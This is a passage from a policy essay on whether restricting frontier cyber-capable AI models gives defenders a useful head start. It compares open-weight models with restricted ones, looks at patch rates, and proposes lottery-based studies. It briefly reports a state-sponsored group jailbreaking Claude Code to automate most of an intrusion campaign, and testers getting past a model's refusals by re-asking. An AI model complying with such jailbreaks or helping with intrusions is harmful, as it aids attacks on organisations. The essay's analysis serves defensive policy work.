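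Open-weight models took longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones needing more than ten years' experience. It also ran models ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry made a similar comparison for a later model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

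| Test | Open-weight model | How far it trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. At r = 0.3, a ten-month head start would leave 5% of the flaws open, a seven-month one would leave 12%, and a four-month one would leave 30%.

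Tests on simulated networks may better indicate how a model would perform in a whole attack, but AISI considers them weaker evidence than its task results because it has far fewer networks than tasks. When a model got stuck on a network, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep to a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so they may trail by slightly less than the results suggest.

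These models are also cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

If the lag of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it in October or November 2026. But AISI warned that its results don't predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat that jump. A separate test suggests they may need longer. On 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave results for Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind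 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that the test covered 41 recent V8 flaws and that the best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%.

The difference between 24% and 32% on 41 flaws is about three flaws, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The gap with the American models is much too large to dismiss this way. Open-weight models seem to be closer on general hacking tasks than on exploiting a hardened browser, so the length of the head start may vary by ability.

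The leading models have since improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model in August, failed every time. Defenders with the newest models may therefore get a new head start with each generation, along with another set of flaws to repair.

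Companies can also misjudge when defenders' head start begins. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Greg Brockman acknowledged in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. If a company is already selling a model with a dangerous ability it doesn't know about, attackers may discover that ability at the same time as defenders.

### Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

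Overall test scores don't show whether a cheaper model would find the flaws that matter. A weaker model might solve fewer test puzzles but still find half the flaws in a neglected program. Anthropic evidently thinks public models are useful for this work, because its Claude Security product uses models such as Opus 4.8 to scan code and suggest patches.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested how much finding weaknesses depends on the tools around a model. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and searched for them with an open-weight model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware. They gave it hand-built tools that looked for suspicious patterns in the code, supplied prepared attacks and checked whether the program mishandled memory. The whole system found all nine weaknesses. Without those tools, the model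 caused no crashes that confirmed a weakness, and it identified the right line of code for only two of the nine.

The experiment used a small, artificial sample of nine weaknesses planted in one program. Its results also depended mostly on the hand-built tools, so it doesn't show that a tiny model equals Mythos. But a flaw is just as useful to an attacker whichever part of the system finds it.

Riegler and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, which automatically improves the tools and instructions around a model. Its developers ran it on a web browser with a mid-sized open-weight model and found ten previously unknown flaws. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. This is the strongest evidence that attackers could find serious flaws without a restricted model. But the run took 192 graphics processors and seven days,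 so a government or a rich criminal group could do the same, but most individual hackers could not.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it also require different skills. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 rarely turned flaws into working exploits, while Mythos Preview succeeded far more often. A public model may be enough for a defender who only needs to find and fix a flaw, even if an attacker would need a more capable model to exploit it. This strengthens the case for restricting exploit writing while leaving code review open to everyone.

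A fair test would give each model the same old version of a program, the same tools and the same budget, then count how many of the flaws found by the restricted model each one finds by itself. Showing a cheap model only the faulty part of the code is a much easier test, because the model doesn't have to search the rest of the program.

### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group jailbroke the tool, built its own software around it and automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security. This was the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly planned and carried out. The operation that Anthropic documented in September 2026, against roughly 50 organisations, also relied heavily on agents.

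The November campaign took place months before Mythos Preview existed, so attackers evidently didn't need a restricted model to automate much of their work. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that mid-tier models are good enough to help attackers, who use AI for phishing, scouting targets, writing malware and avoiding detection.

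Repairing software flaws does little against some methods of attack. An attacker who tricks an employee into handing over a password can log in to a fully patched system. A head start in finding flaws should therefore mainly reduce attacks that exploit them, and a study that counted all attacks together could easily miss the effect.

Two disclosed campaigns are also a poor sample. AI companies find attackers by monitoring their own services, so they can't see what people do with open-weight models that run elsewhere. The number of known cases could rise because attackers use AI more or because companies get better at detecting it. To judge restricted access, researchers would need to know which model each attacker used and whether the attack would have failed with a weaker one.

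### The time from disclosure to attack

If AI helps attackers turn patches and public reports into exploits, attacks should begin sooner after a flaw becomes public. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 baseline from Ablon and Bogart, who found that skilled researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. That figure doesn't measure how long it took criminals to first use a flaw, and it can't show what changed in 2026.

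Writing exploits has very likely become faster for people with the best models. OpenAI's Linux run cost about $1,280 for each flaw the system found and exploited, which is probably less than an expert earns in three weeks. But an attacker must also choose victims, reach their systems and avoid detection, so faster exploit writing may not shorten the time to a real attack by the same amount.

Comparing average delays between publication and attack across different years can mislead. A flaw published in October 2026 can't yet have a recorded delay of more than about two months, while one from 2024 can have a delay of two years. The newest flaws will therefore seem to be attacked sooner even if attackers haven't become faster. A safer comparison uses the share of each month's flaws that attackers used within 30 days of publication.

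Better detection can also shorten the measured delay, because defenders notice the first attack sooner. Researchers should separately analyse flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them, since faster patching couldn't have prevented those attacks. They would also need to compare flaws of similar severity, in products with similar numbers of users, because the large number of AI-discovered bugs has changed what developers disclose.

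### Whether fixes arrive in time

Anthropic's open-source reports provide a rough estimate of r. Judging by the totals on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers patched about 3% of the outstanding reported flaws each month between late May and early November. At that rate, a six-month head start would leave about 82% of the reported flaws unpatched.

This is probably too pessimistic for software in general, since Anthropic misses some repairs and curl, for example, dealt with most of the real problems in its scanner reports within two weeks. But the 3% doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches, and it excludes flaws that haven't been confirmed yet. Repair speed varies so much between projects that a single average would not describe any one of them well.

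The fastest repairs also remove a disproportionate share of the risk if teams fix the most dangerous flaws first. A company that fixes 20% of its flaws could remove most of the danger if those are the ones an attacker can reach from the internet. The head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

### Objections to restricting access

Many critics point out that refusals and vetting delays slow down honest defenders. Hugging Face, for example, had to use a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a live attack. In a later IAPS memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Glasswing and Trusted Access important but limited in scope, and want the US government to expand on them.

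Supporters can reply that the excluded defenders still benefit from repairs to widely used software, and that anyone can use filtered models such as Fable and Astra for much ordinary defensive work. This reply, like the case for concentrating access, gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts.

Another objection is that capable attackers will use other models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments find China already has similar abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Denying a European hospital access to Mythos does not slow down Chinese intelligence if it has its own equivalent.

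Commey separates attackers who can find substitutes from opportunists who can't. A government may steal or build a model, and if it does so faster than ordinary defenders can get a substitute, restriction gives it a relative advantage. A teenager or a small criminal gang may have no alternative until a good open-weight model appears, so restriction delays them much more. In Commey's calculations, permanent restriction was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was low, and in 38% when it was high.

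Restricted access is therefore easier to justify as protection against common criminals than against major powers. Policymakers who cite China as a reason for it need to explain which Chinese attackers it would delay, and for how long.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws before attackers use them is a more effective strategy than tiering access to the best tools. Defenders have always had to do this, and AI hasn't changed that. But the strategy is only partly an alternative, since the companies restrict access to give defenders time for this work. R Street's point is still a good argument against treating the restriction as an achievement in itself.

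Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restricted access, acknowledge that it makes AI companies' claims difficult to verify. Outside researchers can't test a model they can't use, and the companies that can use it often have contracts or business interests that discourage criticism. Government testers such as AISI have confirmed that several restricted models are very capable, but their tests don't show whether the approved users have made anything safer.

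Even the companies' records of their own repairs need careful reading. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a recent effort to find and fix flaws in its systems, and published a chart of the serious findings it had marked completed. According to a note on the chart, a finding could be marked completed without independent verification of the installed fix. Companies have good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but much less reason to keep the dates secret once users have installed the repair.

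### Why counts of flaws can't settle the question

The large totals from Glasswing and Daybreak show that the models find real problems, but not how many remain. Finding 900 serious flaws is a great improvement if a program has 1,000, but if it has 100,000, an attacker who searches it next month will find flaws almost as easily as before.

Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in a program by having two teams search it separately. Suppose one finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 50 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 150 may be about a quarter of all the flaws, which would make the total about 600. Together the teams have found 300, so about 300 would remain. But similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than if the searches were independent, and the estimate is too low.

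A count of discovered flaws also gives equal weight to a flaw in unused test code and one that would let an attacker take over a hospital's systems. The count rises when a company spends more on searching, even if nobody repairs anything, and falls when a program becomes safer because fewer flaws remain to find. It can't show whether a public model would have found the same flaws, or whether an attacker would ever have used them.

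### A study that could

A better study would compare similar organisations that get access at different times. Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations in April and 150 more in June, so researchers could compare how much each group's security improved in between. Suppose outside testers could break into 60% of the organisations in each group before April, but only 40% of the early group and 50% of the later group in June. The early group would probably have improved by ten percentage points without access, as the later group did, so the estimated effect of access is the remaining ten points.

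The organisations that received access differed from those that didn't. Anthropic chose its April partners for the reach of their software, and many were large technology companies with excellent security teams. They might have improved faster than the others even without Mythos Preview. It would be fairer to compare the last organisations admitted in June with those that narrowly missed out, but that would be possible only if Anthropic kept a ranking and was willing to share it.

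A lottery would be an even better test. When a company has more qualified applicants than places, it could pair organisations in the same sector with similar size and security staffing, then randomly choose which of each pair gets access first. The other would get it six months later. The lottery would not reduce the number of places, and applicants facing an emergency could get access without it. OpenAI could have done this when it gave GPT-6 Cyber to some Red customers weeks before the rest.

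Both groups should get the best public model and the same help from engineers during those six months. Otherwise, researchers might mistake improvements from free credits or extra attention for effects of the restricted model.

The main outcome should be whether attackers can reach a target agreed in advance, rather than the number of flaws found. To measure this, independent testers could try to break into each organisation with the owner's permission, without knowing which organisations have access to the restricted AI. They would use the best available open-weight model for a fixed amount of time, once at the start and again after six months. The researchers should also record how long each serious flaw went unfixed on real machines, and publish their plan before they see any results.

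Testing each organisation in this way makes a study of realistic size possible. If access cut the testers' success rate from 60% to 40%, a study would need about 95 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total of 190 is about the size of Glasswing in June. A study that counted real break-ins would need to be much larger because they are rarer. If access cut the share of organisations suffering a serious break-in from 5% to 3%, the study would need about 1,500 in each group.

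A lottery would still underestimate the benefit of giving access to software makers. If Microsoft is in the group with access, its fixes also protect Windows machines in the group without access, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The study should focus on organisations' own programs and settings, and examine widely used software separately.

For that software, researchers could keep a copy of each program as it was on the day its maker got the restricted model. Whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, they would run it on the old copy with good tools and a realistic attacker's budget, and note which of the flaws found by the maker it also finds. That would directly measure the head start for each flaw. They could then check what share of machines still lacked the fix when the open-weight model came out, which the formula exp(−rL) can only estimate.
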